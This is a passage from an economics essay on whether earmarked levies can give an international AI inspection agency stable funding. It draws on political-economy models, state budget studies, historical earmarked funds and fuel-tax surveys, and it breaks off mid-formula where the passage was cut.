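Cost recovery offers some protection if one of the five firms stops paying, because the agency can bill the other four $125 million each instead of $100 million, though they will object to covering for a competitor. A reserve would cover the gap without that dispute. To last one year, it must equal the largest payer's annual contribution, which is $100 million with five equal firms, $110 million with states paying on the UN scale, and $400 million with one state collecting 80 percent of a passed-on levy.

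## Theory: can earmarking bind later governments?

A reserve fund can keep an oversight agency running through a bad year, but not through a decade in which its largest payer has decided to stop paying. A government that wants lasting oversight faces a commitment problem, because it has to expect that some later government won't want it and will have the same power to make laws. *Financing environmental expenditures through the earmarking of taxes and charges* (2020) describes how governments that need to save money usually cut environmental programmes first, which makes the programmes' funding stop and start. AI oversight, which has few voters behind it, could easily face the same cuts and interruptions.

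Economists have modelled two versions of the problem. In one, an election brings in a government with different aims. In the other, the same government stays in office but changes its mind once firms have acted on its promises.

### A successor who might waste the money

Craig Brett and Michael Keen analysed how elections affect earmarking in *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes* (2000). In their model, a good politician spends tax revenue in the public interest and a bad one wastes it. The incumbent doesn't know which type will win the next election, and voters can't be sure which type the incumbent is. The incumbent first decides whether to earmark the revenue of an environmental tax. The winner of the election then spends the money within any limits the incumbent set.

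Earmarking helps a good incumbent by limiting what a bad successor can do. It also signals to voters that the incumbent is good, because a bad politician who hopes to waste the revenue would never agree to tie it up, as Glazer and Proost (2008) explain in their summary of the model in *Signaling Commitment by Excessive Spending*. Ergas, in *New policies create a new politics*, adds that the signal works only if the reserved purpose is valuable to the public and worthless to a bad politician. A levy reserved for AI inspections would fail that test if the minister's friends owned the inspection company.

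Earmarking also prevents a good successor from moving the money to something more useful. A example with invented numbers, much simpler than the original model, shows how an incumbent might weigh the two risks. A levy will raise $100 million next year. If AI risks turn out as expected, spending it on oversight will produce benefits worth $200 million. If another problem has become more urgent, oversight will produce only $50 million. Other programmes would produce $120 million in either case, and a bad successor who could spend the money freely would produce no benefits.

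| Chance that another problem becomes more urgent | Expected benefit if a good successor chooses freely | Expected benefit under an earmark | Earmarking pays if the chance of a bad successor is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $180 million | $163 million | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | $160 million | $125 million | 22 percent |
| 75 percent | $140 million | $88 million | 38 percent |

The less certain the incumbent is about future needs, the more reason she must have to distrust her successor before an earmark is worthwhile.

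The case for an earmark also depends heavily on what the successor would do with the money. Successors usually have different priorities, but spending an AI levy on hospitals, for example, is not waste. If the successor would always choose the other programmes, worth $120 million, the chance of losing the election needed to justify an earmark rises from 10 to 29 percent in the first row and to 88 percent in the second. In the third row, even certain defeat would not justify one. The case for earmarking is therefore much stronger when the successor would waste the money than when it would spend it on different priorities.

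### A government that changes its own mind

A government that stays in power can also break its own promises. *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* illustrates this with a carbon tax. A high tax would lead firms to invest in cleaner technology. Once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices and win votes. Firms that foresee the cut don't invest. Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if a government wants to announce it in advance but no longer wants to carry it out when the time comes.

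Marsiliani and Renström (2000), in *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy*, ask whether earmarking can solve this. In their two-period model, one person elected by majority vote decides on taxes, public services and spending to reduce pollution. They compare her choices with and without the ability to bind herself in advance, then add a rule that reserves tax revenue. The rule brings policy closer to what she would choose if she could bind herself, but cannot fully reproduce it, so they call earmarking a partial commitment.

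Such a rule can fall short when applied to an AI levy. Suppose the levy raises $150 million and the government has promised to spend all of it on inspection. AI companies respond by building systems that record how their models behave, after which the government values only the first $60 million of inspection more than new schools. If the revenue is pooled, the government moves the other $90 million to schools. An earmark prevents this, but the government can still lower the levy, which returns money to the companies. Since it would rather have schools than lower taxes for AI companies, it might cut the levy only to $90 million. The agency would then get $30 million more than under pooling and $60 million less than the government promised.

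An earmark also gives companies a direct financial reason to lobby for a smaller inspection budget, because that budget can fall only if the levy does. Under pooling, a company pays the same tax whether or not the government cuts the budget.

Some commitments are useful even if the government may abandon them. Glazer and Proost's 2008 model concerns a project that succeeds only if a private firm invests before the government has finished its part. The firm doesn't know how serious the government is. Suppose an AI agency would be worth $300 million to the government and cost $200 million to set up. A serious government has an 80 percent chance of still wanting the agency next year, and a less serious one has a 50 percent chance. Either can commit money now that it will lose if it abandons the agency.

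The half-hearted government breaks even when it commits

π(V − C) / (1 − π) = 0.5 × ($300 million − $200 million) / 0.5 = $100 million,

where π is its chance of going ahead, V the value of the agency and C the cost. It would lose by committing more. At $100 million, the committed government still expects to gain $60 million if the firm invests. A company that is considering whether to build a secure facility for inspectors can therefore take any larger commitment as good evidence that the government is serious.

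Only some earmarks provide this evidence. Glazer and Proost point out that reserving a road's tolls for the road proves nothing, because a government that never builds the road never collects a toll. A petrol tax reserved for the road raises money whether or not the road is built. By the same reasoning, companies would learn little from a promise to fund an AI agency from its own inspection fees, but more from a levy on AI sales that starts before the agency opens.

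### Companies as watchdogs

Earmarking might also protect an agency's work by giving taxpayers a reason to watch it. Dhillon and Perroni (2000), in *Tax Earmarking and Grass-roots Accountability*, model two public agencies that know their own costs and can exaggerate them to work less hard. Any taxpayer can spend time and money checking an agency, and one check is enough to expose a false claim. The agency must then work properly and pay a penalty.

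Checking is worthwhile only if it lowers the taxpayer's own bill by enough. Under pooling, all the taxpayers share the cost of both agencies. Under earmarking, half of them pay for one agency and half for the other, so each bears twice as much of any exaggeration by the agency she pays for. Taxpayers will therefore check an agency even if it cheats less often. Dhillon and Perroni's formulas imply that the frequency of cheating under earmarking, as a share of its frequency under pooling, is

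½ × (1 − m)^(1/N),

where N is the total number of taxpayers and m is the chance that at least one of them checks the agency. With ten taxpayers and an even chance of a check, the result is 47 percent, and it can never exceed one half. The chance of a check is the same under both systems, because it depends only on what the agency gains by cheating and on the penalty.

A handful of AI companies would monitor spending better than millions of citizens would, but only under a cost-recovery assessment, where each company would bear a large share of any waste. Under a fixed-rate levy, exposing waste would not change what a company owes.

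The model also gives no reason to expect checks on quality, since Dhillon and Perroni hold the service constant. An AI company might complain that inspectors had been too lenient with a competitor, and it would have the expertise to know, but it would have no reason to complain about leniency toward its own models. The companies' scrutiny would mostly keep costs down, so someone who doesn't pay the levy, such as an independent panel with access to the test results, would have to check quality.

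*Tax Earmarking and Political Participation* (Ahrenshop 2024), a study of Ghana, found that citizens press for accountability no more under earmarking than under general taxation. This fits Dhillon and Perroni's warning that taxpayers will check an agency only if there are not too many of them, so the finding is weak evidence about how a group of five corporations would behave.

### What makes an earmark harder to undo

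An earmark can bind a later government only if repealing it is harder than refusing an annual appropriation. A legislature that can pass a law can normally repeal it. In their earlier paper on bundling, Glazer and Proost list as an unsolved puzzle why a future government would respect an earmark its predecessor set.

If the legislature does nothing, an appropriation ends but a permanent earmark continues. In a country like the United States, where two chambers and a president normally have to agree, any one of them can block an appropriation, but all three must agree to repeal an earmark (unless Congress overrides a veto).

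Suppose each of the three has a 10 percent chance of being hostile to AI oversight in any year, independently of the others and of earlier years, and that a single refusal or repeal ends the funding. The table shows the chance that the funding lasts ten years, and includes a country where one parliamentary majority decides everything.

| Arrangement | Three bodies must agree | One majority decides |
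|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | 4 percent | 35 percent |
| Earmark that needs renewal every five years | 53 percent | 35 percent |
| Permanent earmark | 99 percent | 35 percent |

The first column exaggerates the difference. Legislatures often settle budget disputes with a smaller sum or a temporary extension, and when one party controls all three bodies, the United States is closer to the second column. Even so, earmarking can add a lot of protection where power is divided, though very little where it is not. It also protects better against an indifferent government than a hostile one. A finance minister looking for savings may not think a small levy is worth a new law, but a government elected on a promise to end AI inspections will pass one.

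A hostile government can also undercut an earmark without repealing it, by cutting other money for the same purpose. According to the Mercatus Center, an American research institute, only 4 of 15 types of state earmark clearly raised spending on their purpose.

If earmarks do bind, politicians who are about to lose power should be especially keen on them. Novarro (2004), in *Do Policy-Makers Earmark to Constrain their Successors*, tested this with American environmental laws. She found that Democrats with a large majority that they lost at the next election were less likely to earmark money for the environment. Her further results didn't support the explanation that growing opposition had stopped them. They may not have expected to lose, or may have doubted that an earmark would survive their defeat.

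Jackson (2013), in *Tax earmarking, party politics and gubernatorial veto*, argues the opposite, that powerful politicians earmark to put their policies beyond the reach of future governments. His theory predicts more earmarking in states where one party controls the government or can override the governor's veto. But a dominant party finds it easier to pass laws of every kind, so frequent earmarking under one-party control would not prove that the party meant to bind later governments.

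Anesi (2006), in *Earmarked Taxation and Political Competition*, finds that electoral pressure encourages earmarking in some cases and discourages it in others. A party can use an earmark to take an issue out of an election, while an incumbent whose position is popular may prefer to leave the issue open. For example, a government that voters trusted on AI safety might choose not to earmark money for inspectors, so that voters would worry about its opponents cutting their funding. *목적세의 도입과 폐지* (2009), a Korean model, explains the abolition of earmarked taxes by the same political calculations as their introduction. On that view, an earmark lasts as long as the balance of support that produced it, and its legal form only delays abolition somewhat.

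### Statutes, constitutions and treaties

A government that wants more delay can choose a stronger legal form.

| Legal form | What it takes to change | How a hostile government can avoid changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | A new statute | Leave the rate alone while the agency's costs rise, or cut its other funding |
| Constitutional rule | Usually a supermajority, sometimes with a referendum or regional consent | Charge loosely related spending to the reserved account |
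| Treaty | Often the consent of two-thirds of the members or more | Withhold the money, or give notice and leave |

A constitutional rule gives an earmark the strongest domestic protection, but few governments could obtain one for AI oversight. An amendment to the US Constitution needs ratification by three-quarters of the states, and in Britain a later parliament can change any constitutional rule by ordinary law. A country with enough support for AI inspection to pass a constitutional rule would have little need to protect it. The details would also be hard to update, so a definition of "frontier model" might stay in force long after engineers had stopped using the term.

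A treaty is easier to obtain and brings in other governments, which may object if one of them stops paying. But a high threshold for amendments protects only against members that want to change the rules and stay. If 21 states join a treaty that requires a two-thirds vote to change the levy, eight of them can block a reduction. If one of them collects 80 percent of the money, it can still end most of the agency's income by leaving, and the other 20 have no vote on its departure.

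The notice period matters more in such a case. With a budget of $500 million, one year's notice secures at most $400 million from the largest payer, and three years' notice at most $1.2 billion. Longer notice makes the agency's funding more secure but may discourage that state from joining, because it doesn't know what it will want to do with the money in three years. Brett and Keen's incumbent might refuse to earmark for the same reason. Even the notice period depends on the state's good faith, since nobody can seize the revenue of a government that breaks its word.

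Governments can have a rational reason to act in good faith. Glazer and Proost count a treaty promise to spend money as a kind of earmark, and note that it can work without a court if each government pays only as long as the others do. In the earlier example of ten countries sharing a $500 million agency, a country that stops paying might get the full $100 million benefit for one year while the others cover its share, then nothing once they close the agency. A country that keeps paying gains a net $50 million every year. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, paying is worth $50 million / (1 − *d*), which is at least $100 million if *d* is one half or more. Most governments are that patient, though perhaps not in their last year in office.

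Threatening to close the agency if one country defects would not work because the threat isn't believable. The nine remaining countries could keep the agency going for about $56 million each, which is still far less than it is worth to them. Withholding services from the defector is a more plausible threat, but the defector would still benefit from safer AI elsewhere.

### Room to change course

A later government that wants to cut oversight may be right to do so. In five years, governments may find that one kind of model needs much less inspection than they had feared, or that national regulators do the work better. They may also find that they need an agency several times larger. A law that is hard to repeal can be just as hard to expand, so entrenching a $50 million budget today might leave the agency with $50 million when it needs $500 million.

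Ergas sees an unavoidable conflict between keeping policy credible and stable, which helps firms plan, and changing it as preferences and information change. He also thinks reserving revenue for a programme gives it a monopoly over the money, which can keep it going even if it is inefficient. His examples are European road and congestion charges that governments reserved for public transport, where many of the projects brought very low returns. A more secure earmark is also worth more to the groups that benefit, so they will lobby harder for it. For an AI levy, these groups would include testing companies, consultants and people who worry about catastrophe.

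A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, lets funding lapse for an agency that deserves to close. In the table above, renewal every five years keeps about half the protection of a permanent earmark where three bodies must agree. It also gives opponents a date to prepare for, and any one of the three bodies can then end the levy by doing nothing. The clause would be safer if renewal dates fell between elections and the legislature had to vote two years before the money ran out, which would leave time for a second attempt.

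A compulsory review is gentler than a sunset clause. The law could require an independent evaluation every five years and a vote on its recommendations, but the levy would continue if the vote failed. This protects the income from deadlock, though a legislature that avoids difficult decisions could leave a bad agency in place for decades. The choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Closing a useful inspectorate by accident could do great damage, while running a useless one for another five years would waste at most $2.5 billion at $500 million a year. That favours review, unless a bad agency also does harm by certifying dangerous models as safe.

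Capping the earmark also limits the waste. If the law reserves only the first $500 million of a levy that raises $1.76 billion and sends the rest to the general budget, a later government has less to gain from repeal. The cap should rise with costs, because inflation would otherwise gradually erode the earmark's value.

Governments could also combine a guaranteed minimum with an annual appropriation. The levy might guarantee $200 million for permanent staff and secure computing facilities, which the agency will need under almost any forecast. The legislature would then decide each year how much to add for particular inspections. As in the example based on Brett and Keen, earmarking makes most sense for spending whose value is least in doubt.

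### Income, mandate and agency

An earmark protects an inspectorate's income. The inspectorate also needs a mandate, meaning the legal duty and power to do its work, and it must be an organisation whose leaders can act without a minister's permission. A hostile government could leave the full $500 million in place but abolish the right to enter a laboratory. It could also appoint a director who doesn't want to inspect anyone, and a protected income was little help against that at the US consumer finance regulator.

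*Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* proposes solving the problem of broken carbon-tax promises by giving the decision to an independent environmental policymaker, much as many governments have let a central bank set interest rates. This protects the decision-maker rather than the revenue. For AI, a treaty could give the oversight agency's director a fixed term and let the agency choose which models to inspect, while members kept control of its budget. The agency could then change its methods quickly without asking legislatures to rewrite the levy. But members that disliked its choices could still cut its funding, so independence and a guaranteed minimum income work better together.

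The levy's rate, the agency's organisation and inspectors' access to frontier laboratories need not last equally long. A government could let the rate expire after five years, review the organisation after ten, and require three years' notice before it withdrew access. Access may deserve the longest notice because a legislature can restore a lost budget within a year, but in a year without access a company might release several models that no outsider had tested.

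## Budget records: does earmarked money reach its purpose and add to it?

An earmark can remain in law through every election without increasing an agency's budget. Suppose a country's AI safety institute receives $100 million a year in general funding, and the legislature then reserves for it a levy that raises $40 million a year. If the legislature also cuts the institute's general funding by $40 million, its budget is still $100 million.

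| | Levy | General funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levy | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| After the levy | $40 million | $60 million | $100 million |

This is complete crowding out, and it is legal because the institute gets every dollar of the levy. If the ministry had cut general funding by only $10 million, the institute would have gained $30 million, or 75 cents for each earmarked dollar. Economists call this partial gain the flypaper effect, because some of the money sticks where it lands.

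Pooled money also increases spending on most purposes, since governments usually spread extra revenue across their budgets. If an earmarked dollar adds 75 cents to the institute's budget and a pooled dollar would have added 30, earmarking accounts for only 45 cents of the increase. An estimate that leaves out this comparison overstates the effect of earmarking.

### Measuring crowding out

Nobody can observe the budget that a legislature would have passed without the earmark. For example, some states promised that lottery money would add to school funding instead of replacing it. But inflation pushes school spending up in most years anyway, so a higher budget doesn't show that a state has kept its promise, as Education Week (1987) explained in its coverage of a study of state lotteries.

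Comparing places with and without an earmark can also mislead. Voters who care about schools may both earmark money for them and spend generously on them, and the earmark can then appear to cause spending that would have happened anyway. If a state instead adopts an earmark because its schools are short of money, the earmark can look less effective than it is. Researchers try to control for income, population and politics, or they follow the same states before and after a change in the law.

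Most of the evidence comes from American states, which publish comparable accounts and differ widely in how much they earmark. *Dedicating Tax Revenue*, a Mercatus Center study (Crowley and Hoffer 2012), reports that Alabama earmarked 84 percent of its revenue in 2005 and Rhode Island 4 percent.

### What an earmarked dollar adds

Dye and McGuire (1992), in *The Effect of Earmarked Revenues On the Level and Composition of Expenditures*, used data from 1984 and 1988 and found that an extra earmarked dollar either left state spending on its purpose unchanged or raised it by much less than a dollar. *Earmarking State Tax Revenues* (Michael, 2012), a brief for Minnesota's legislators, reports that no version of their analysis found an effect on education spending. One version found a small effect on highway spending and a larger one on aid to local governments, but the other versions found neither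 effect. Dye and McGuire did not check whether local governments, which also pay for these services, cut their own spending when state money arrived.

Lotteries allow a closer comparison, because some states reserve the profits for schools and others pool them. Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, followed the states with lotteries over several years. School districts received 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar and about 30 cents of each pooled dollar, so earmarking added 20 to 40 cents. The districts spent at least 80 percent of what they received on schools, which amounts to at least 40 to 56 cents of each earmarked dollar.

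Novarro's estimate in *Does Earmarking Matter?* is in the same range. She finds that a lottery dollar earmarked for schools raises school spending by 36 cents more than a pooled dollar does. She notes that states spend far more on schools than lotteries bring in, so legislators could obey the earmark and still divert the whole amount by cutting other school funding. They diverted only part of it, perhaps because they had made a public promise.

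Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker (2007), in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They compared six states that reserved lottery money for schools with six that pooled it, using data from 1984 to 2001. When lottery revenue grew 1 percentage point faster, school spending grew 0.14 points faster in the pooling states but only 0.07 points faster in the earmarking states, and the latter effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They suggest that voters who hear that a lottery pays for schools may stop pressing for school funding, which lets legislators spend the money elsewhere.

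This study is weaker evidence against earmarking than it appears. The two estimates differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The study also uses growth rates, which make it hard to see how small lotteries are relative to school spending. If lottery profits equal 7 percent of a state's school spending, 1 percent more lottery money is only 0.07 percent of that spending. The result for the earmarking states would then mean that every lottery dollar reached the schools. The 7 percent figure is realistic, because lottery profits were under 2 percent of state revenue in the older research that Pantuosco and colleagues cite.

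Crowley and Hoffer used data on 49 states for 1988, 1993 and 2005 to estimate how an extra earmarked dollar changed spending on its purpose and on everything else. They separated earmarks by tax and by purpose. The table gives some of their results, with an asterisk where the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Earmark | Change in spending on the purpose | Change in other spending |
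|---|---|---|
| Sales tax for education | +$0.23* | +$0.73 |
| Personal income tax for education | +$0.56 | +$0.11* |
| Corporate income tax for education | −$1.83 | +$4.36 |
| Alcohol tax for education | +$15.27 | −$11.63 |
| Sales tax for local governments | +$0.83 | +$0.37* |
| Gasoline tax for highways | +$0.26* | −$0.24* |

They conclude that legislators use popular earmarks to make government bigger. A legislature that could never pass a general tax rise passes a tax for schools, then moves the schools' old funding to other programmes. Total state spending rose with 7 of the 15 earmarks they studied.

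The direction of the results is plausible, but some of the estimates are not. A dollar of alcohol tax cannot add $15 to school budgets. The states that earmark alcohol tax for schools probably differ from the others in ways the analysis missed, and the same problem may distort the less surprising estimates. "No effect" is also too strong a reading of the sales tax result, because the margin of error runs from a loss of about 9 cents to a gain of 56 cents, which overlaps with what Evans and Zhang found for lotteries.

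When Crowley and Hoffer accounted separately for gasoline tax that states had not earmarked, their estimate of how much an earmarked gasoline tax dollar added to highway spending rose from 26 cents to $1.20. But a gasoline tax dollar without an earmark added $1.44, so the earmark itself made no clear difference.

### More recent estimates

Bell, Wehde and Wiens-Strucky (2020), in *Supplement or Supplant?*, studied lottery earmarks for higher education between 1990 and 2009. They compared funding changes in states that adopted an earmark with those in other states over the same years, which removes any permanent difference between the two groups. Appropriations for higher education rose by 5 percent. Scholarships based on grades rose by 135 percent, while aid based on financial need fell by about 12 percent. An earmark for "AI oversight" might similarly increase funding for published safety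 ratings and reduce it for slow work that few voters notice.

Earmarking can also reduce private giving. Daniel Jones, in *Education's gambling problem*, found that donations to educational organisations fell when a state introduced a lottery for education. He attributes the fall to donors reacting to the well-publicised new money, since the organisations did not seem to have reduced their fundraising. He found no evidence that the states significantly increased their own education spending.

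Earmarking worked better in North Carolina. The state distributes a pool of sales tax revenue to local governments, which must spend it on schools, community colleges and economic development. *Dollars, Desks, and Development* (Combs and Afonso, 2025) found that the money mostly added to school spending, and that larger transfers were more likely to raise spending on the chosen programmes. A finance officer can easily offset a small transfer by cutting general-budget funding for the same programme, but a large transfer may exceed the amount available to cut.

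That may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Education is usually one of a state's largest expenses, so legislators have plenty of general funding to withdraw when earmarked money comes in. Roads have less general funding to withdraw because the gasoline tax already pays for much of them, and the typical state reserved about 96 percent of that tax for roads in 2005. Crowley and Hoffer cite a 2009 study by Nesbit and Kraft in which a dollar earmarked for highways raised highway spending by about a dollar. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from small samples and from differences between states that no control variable captures.

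The lottery studies that compare earmarked with pooled money seem the most relevant to an AI levy, and they suggest that earmarking a dollar adds perhaps 20 to 40 cents to spending on its intended purpose. That gain is much smaller than a voter would expect from a law that promises the whole dollar.

### Funds that governments froze or diverted

These American studies mostly assume the earmarked money arrives, but McCleary's review for the World Bank describes governments that withheld it. The Bank had encouraged poor countries to reserve fuel taxes for roads, hoping that reliable funding would speed up construction and cut costs. By 1985 an internal paper called the results disappointing in almost every case.

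The review draws on later evaluations of road funds in the Central African Republic, Colombia, Ghana, Mali and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). When general budgets ran short, Ghana temporarily froze its fund's money and Mali diverted money to other uses. In Zaire, the government and public enterprises stopped paying their fuel bills, which included the fuel tax. Inflation also reduced what the funds could buy, because a tax set as a fixed amount of cash per litre loses value each year unless officials raise it.

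The funds got around slow budget procedures, and more reliable payment made it easier to hire private contractors through competitive bidding. In Ghana, spending on road maintenance and repair rose sharply. McCleary attributes the increase to the government's determination to rebuild a ruined network, and thinks general funding could have achieved much the same. He relies on case histories, without a matched group of countries that pooled their fuel taxes, so he cannot establish how the roads would have fared without the funds.

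Earmarks can also multiply. Turkey's special funds grew from the equivalent of 8 percent of central government revenue in 1983 to more than 20 percent in 1987, and no central authority supervised them. Until shortly before the review, one fund taxed farm exports while another subsidised them at the same rate. In Colombia, a public commission recommended abolishing earmarks in 1986, but the government did little and added a few small ones. These cases and the frozen road funds suggest that even earmarks that are hard to repeal can be easy to evade.

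McCleary was more favourable to a Colombian charge on landowners. A city first chose a project, such as a new street, and then divided its cost among the owners whose land would gain value. This resembles a cost-recovery assessment, since the city decided on the spending before billing the owners. But the cities collected much less than they had charged, partly because of exemptions and cost overruns.

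Legislatures can also get around constitutional protection. According to Michael, Minnesota's legislators imposed a special tax on lottery games just before a 1990 vote on dedicating lottery proceeds to the environment. The tax sent part of the proceeds to the general fund, although later legislatures returned the money to environmental purposes.

### The tax that outlived Britain's Road Fund

Britain set up its Road Fund in 1920 and funded it with the annual duty on motor vehicles. The fund's yearly surpluses made it an obvious target. In 1926 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, took a third of the money, arguing that much motoring was a luxury. He also objected to the fund in principle because he expected motorists to claim moral ownership of the roads they had paid for.

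Parliament ended the earmark with an ordinary Finance Act in 1936. The duty then went to the Treasury, and the fund relied on government grants until Parliament wound it up in 1955. Many people in Britain still call the duty "road tax" and believe it pays for the roads.

The earmark lasted 16 years, but the tax it helped justify is still in force. A government could likewise introduce a levy on AI companies to pay for inspectors and later spend the proceeds on something else. The companies would have good reason to ask for a law that ends the levy if the earmark ends. An oversight agency might support such a law too, since it would remove the treasury's main motive for diverting the money.

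### The nuclear waste money that Congress did not spend

The United States has kept a large earmarked fund intact for decades without achieving its purpose. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for disposing of spent fuel from nuclear power stations, and electricity companies paid a fee into the Nuclear Waste Fund to cover the cost. But Congress has to separately approve any spending from the fund, as Zaremba (2026) explains in *The U.S. Has $50 Billion for Nuclear Waste*.

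The government had promised to start taking the fuel in 1998 and still has nowhere to put it. Congress chose a site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but it met fierce political opposition. The Trump administration asked for money to revive the project in fiscal years 2018, 2019 and 2020, and Congress refused each time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Over 99,000 tons of spent fuel are held at 75 sites in 33 states, according to a hearing memo in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026).

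The fund has taken in a total of $62.9 billion and spent $11.5 billion, or 18 percent, by the Department of Energy's accounts. Congress now provides only $12 million a year to oversee the fund and maintain the Yucca Mountain site, according to a budget request from the Department of Energy (2025).

In 2011 electricity companies and state regulators sued, arguing that the government had no disposal programme for them to pay for. They won, and the department stopped collecting the fee in 2014. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) at Columbia University reports that the department expected to owe between $37.6 billion and $44.5 billion for breaking its contracts.

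An AI levy could fail in the same way if the law reserved the revenue but left each year's spending to the legislature. The agency would look well funded but have no money for inspectors, and after a few years the companies could argue in court that they were paying for nothing. To avoid this, the law would have to let the agency spend the money without a further vote. Michael calls this an open appropriation and treats it as a separate decision from earmarking.

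### An agency that kept going without its levy

VicHealth, a health promotion agency in the Australian state of Victoria, continued its work after losing its earmarked tax. Victoria created the agency in 1987 and funded it with a levy on tobacco sales. Much of the early money replaced tobacco companies' sponsorship of sport and the arts. In 1997 Australia's High Court ruled that state tobacco fees of this kind were excise duties, which only the federal parliament may impose. The levy ended, and Victoria's government began funding VicHealth from its general budget, as it still did two decades later.

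The tobacco levy may have mattered most at the beginning, when VicHealth had no track record and no supporters. By 1997 it had ten years of work behind it, and sports clubs relied on its grants. An AI agency might build similar support among the governments and companies that use its test results, though few voters will deal with it as directly as they deal with a football club. VicHealth's survival is only one case, and agencies that closed after losing a levy attract less attention.

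### Is earmarked income steadier?

The evidence on this question is thin. A good test would compare two similar programmes over many years, one funded by an earmarked tax and the other by annual appropriations, but none of the state studies above does this. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, lists relatively guaranteed minimum funding among the advantages of earmarking. Michael agrees that an earmark helps a programme plan ahead, but notes that revenue from some taxes, such as tobacco taxes, shrinks steadily, while revenue from others grows faster than the economy.

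Colorado's marijuana taxes show how much revenue from a young industry can swing. Legal recreational sales to adults began in 2014. Revenue rose from $221 million in 2017 to $396 million in 2021, then fell to $220 million in 2025, according to the Marijuana Policy Project, which campaigns for legalisation. The average year-to-year change was about 15 percent, and the largest fall was 23 percent, in 2022. The group blames lower prices and the loss of out-of-state customers as other states legalised. Revenue from an AI levy could also fall if prices dropped or customers bought elsewhere.

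The decline reduced the Colorado schools' share of marijuana tax revenue by 23 percent, from $108.3 million in one memo from the Colorado General Assembly to $83.3 million in a later one. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers use marijuana taxes to lessen budget shortfall* (2026) reports that legislators also spread about $220 million of marijuana revenue through the budget to help close a $1.5 billion gap, although voters had expected most of it to pay for education and enforcement.

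That gap was about 3 percent of the state's $46.8 billion budget, much smaller than a 23 percent fall in marijuana revenue. But the programmes that governments cut first can lose much more than 3 percent. In Pantuosco and colleagues' study, school budgets were uneven under both systems. When school spending grew 10 percentage points faster than usual in one year, it tended to grow 1.4 points slower the next year in the earmarking states and 3.8 points slower in the pooling states. This weakly suggests that earmarking is associated with steadier budgets, though lottery money was too small a part of school funding to be a likely cause.

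Stable funding isn't always useful. Congress appropriated $12.04 million to oversee the Nuclear Waste Fund in both 2024 and 2025, and the Department of Energy requested the same amount for 2026.

### Old budgets and new agencies

Most of these studies concern schools and roads that governments were already funding. A new international AI agency would start with no general funding, so a levy could hardly crowd out any of its budget in the first year. But national AI safety institutes already depend on general revenue, and a finance minister who has just handed over a levy for international inspections may see less need to fund the country's own testers.

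The larger the levy, the smaller the share of it that governments can offset by cutting their own spending on oversight. Suppose the member states' national institutes together spend $150 million a year. If a new levy gives an international agency $500 million a year and governments respond by closing every national institute, total spending on oversight still rises by $350 million, or 70 cents per levy dollar. If the levy raises only $50 million, cutting the institutes' budgets by a third cancels the whole increase. A small levy is easier to pass, but governments can offset it without anybody noticing.

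In the first case, the loss is more than financial, because national institutes can check the international agency's work and train people who later join it. A treaty could require members to maintain their national spending, but such rules are hard to enforce. Minnesota's constitution forbids legislators from using revenue from one earmarked sales tax to replace existing funding, and Michael reports that they still argue over what counts as replacement.

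Donors to AI safety research might also give less, as donors to education did in Jones's study. That would matter most for independent groups that criticise companies and governments, because an official levy is unlikely to replace their funding.

Crowding out could also happen later without appearing in any budget record. If the agency's work grew to need $800 million while the levy still raised $500 million, members might refuse to contribute the difference because they thought the industry was already paying for oversight. No government would have cut anything, so the accounts would show every levy dollar adding a full dollar to the agency's budget.

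## Surveys and experiments: does earmarking make a tax more acceptable?

Earmarking a dollar of revenue may raise spending on the chosen purpose by only 20 to 40 cents. A government might still earmark an AI levy if voters would otherwise reject it. Most research on whether earmarking makes a tax more acceptable looks at carbon and fuel taxes, which, like an AI levy, charge for an activity that can harm other people. But nearly everyone surveyed in that research buys fuel or electricity, while hardly any voter would pay an AI levy directly.

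### Surveys, experiments and referendums

The simplest method is a stated-preference survey, which asks people whether they would support a tax. It can cover dozens of countries, but respondents don't have to pay the tax they say they support. In a choice experiment, each person chooses repeatedly between proposals that differ in several ways, such as the tax rate and the use of the money. These choices are also hypothetical, but because researchers vary the features at random, they can work out how much extra tax people would accept in return for an earmark.

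In laboratory votes, participants trade in a small artificial market and vote on a tax that changes how much real money they take home. The sums are small, though, and there are no parties, advertisements or finance ministry. A referendum has all three, but voters decide on only one proposal, so nobody can observe how they would have voted on the same tax with a different use for the revenue.

Two votes in Washington State come close to such a comparison. In 2016, voters rejected a carbon tax that would mostly have paid for cuts in other taxes, by 59 to 41 percent. In 2018, they rejected a carbon fee reserved mainly for clean energy and other environmental projects, by 57 to 43 percent. The rates and the elections also differed, and opponents, led by oil companies, spent more than $30 million against the second proposal. Even so, the two-point difference in support is a reason for caution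 about surveys in which earmarking adds 20 or 30 points.

### A fuel tax in Norway

The most detailed estimate comes from Sælen and Kallbekken (2010), in *A choice experiment on fuel taxation and earmarking in Norway*. They asked 1,177 adults to choose between two proposals for changing the fuel tax, eight times each. The proposals raised the tax by up to NOK 4 a litre (NOK 1 was then about 17 US cents) and differed in how the government would use the extra money. Norway does not set tax rates by referendum, so the voting shares below are predictions from a statistical model of the answers.

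| Use of the extra revenue | Voters who would support a rise of NOK 1 | Rise that a quarter of voters would support |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified: general spending or cuts in other taxes | 17 percent | NOK 0.34 |
| Income tax cuts, mainly for people on low incomes | 29 percent | NOK 1.38 |
| Environmental measures, such as public transport and clean technology | 51 percent | NOK 3.39 |

Earmarking the revenue for the environment triples support for a NOK 1 rise, but only to a bare majority. The estimates also imply that about a fifth of voters would rather leave the use of the money unspecified.

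The model also suggests how voters would treat a very small tax. If the use of the money is unspecified, the share who support a rise of *t* kroner is

1 / (1 + e^(0.841 + 0.751*t*)).

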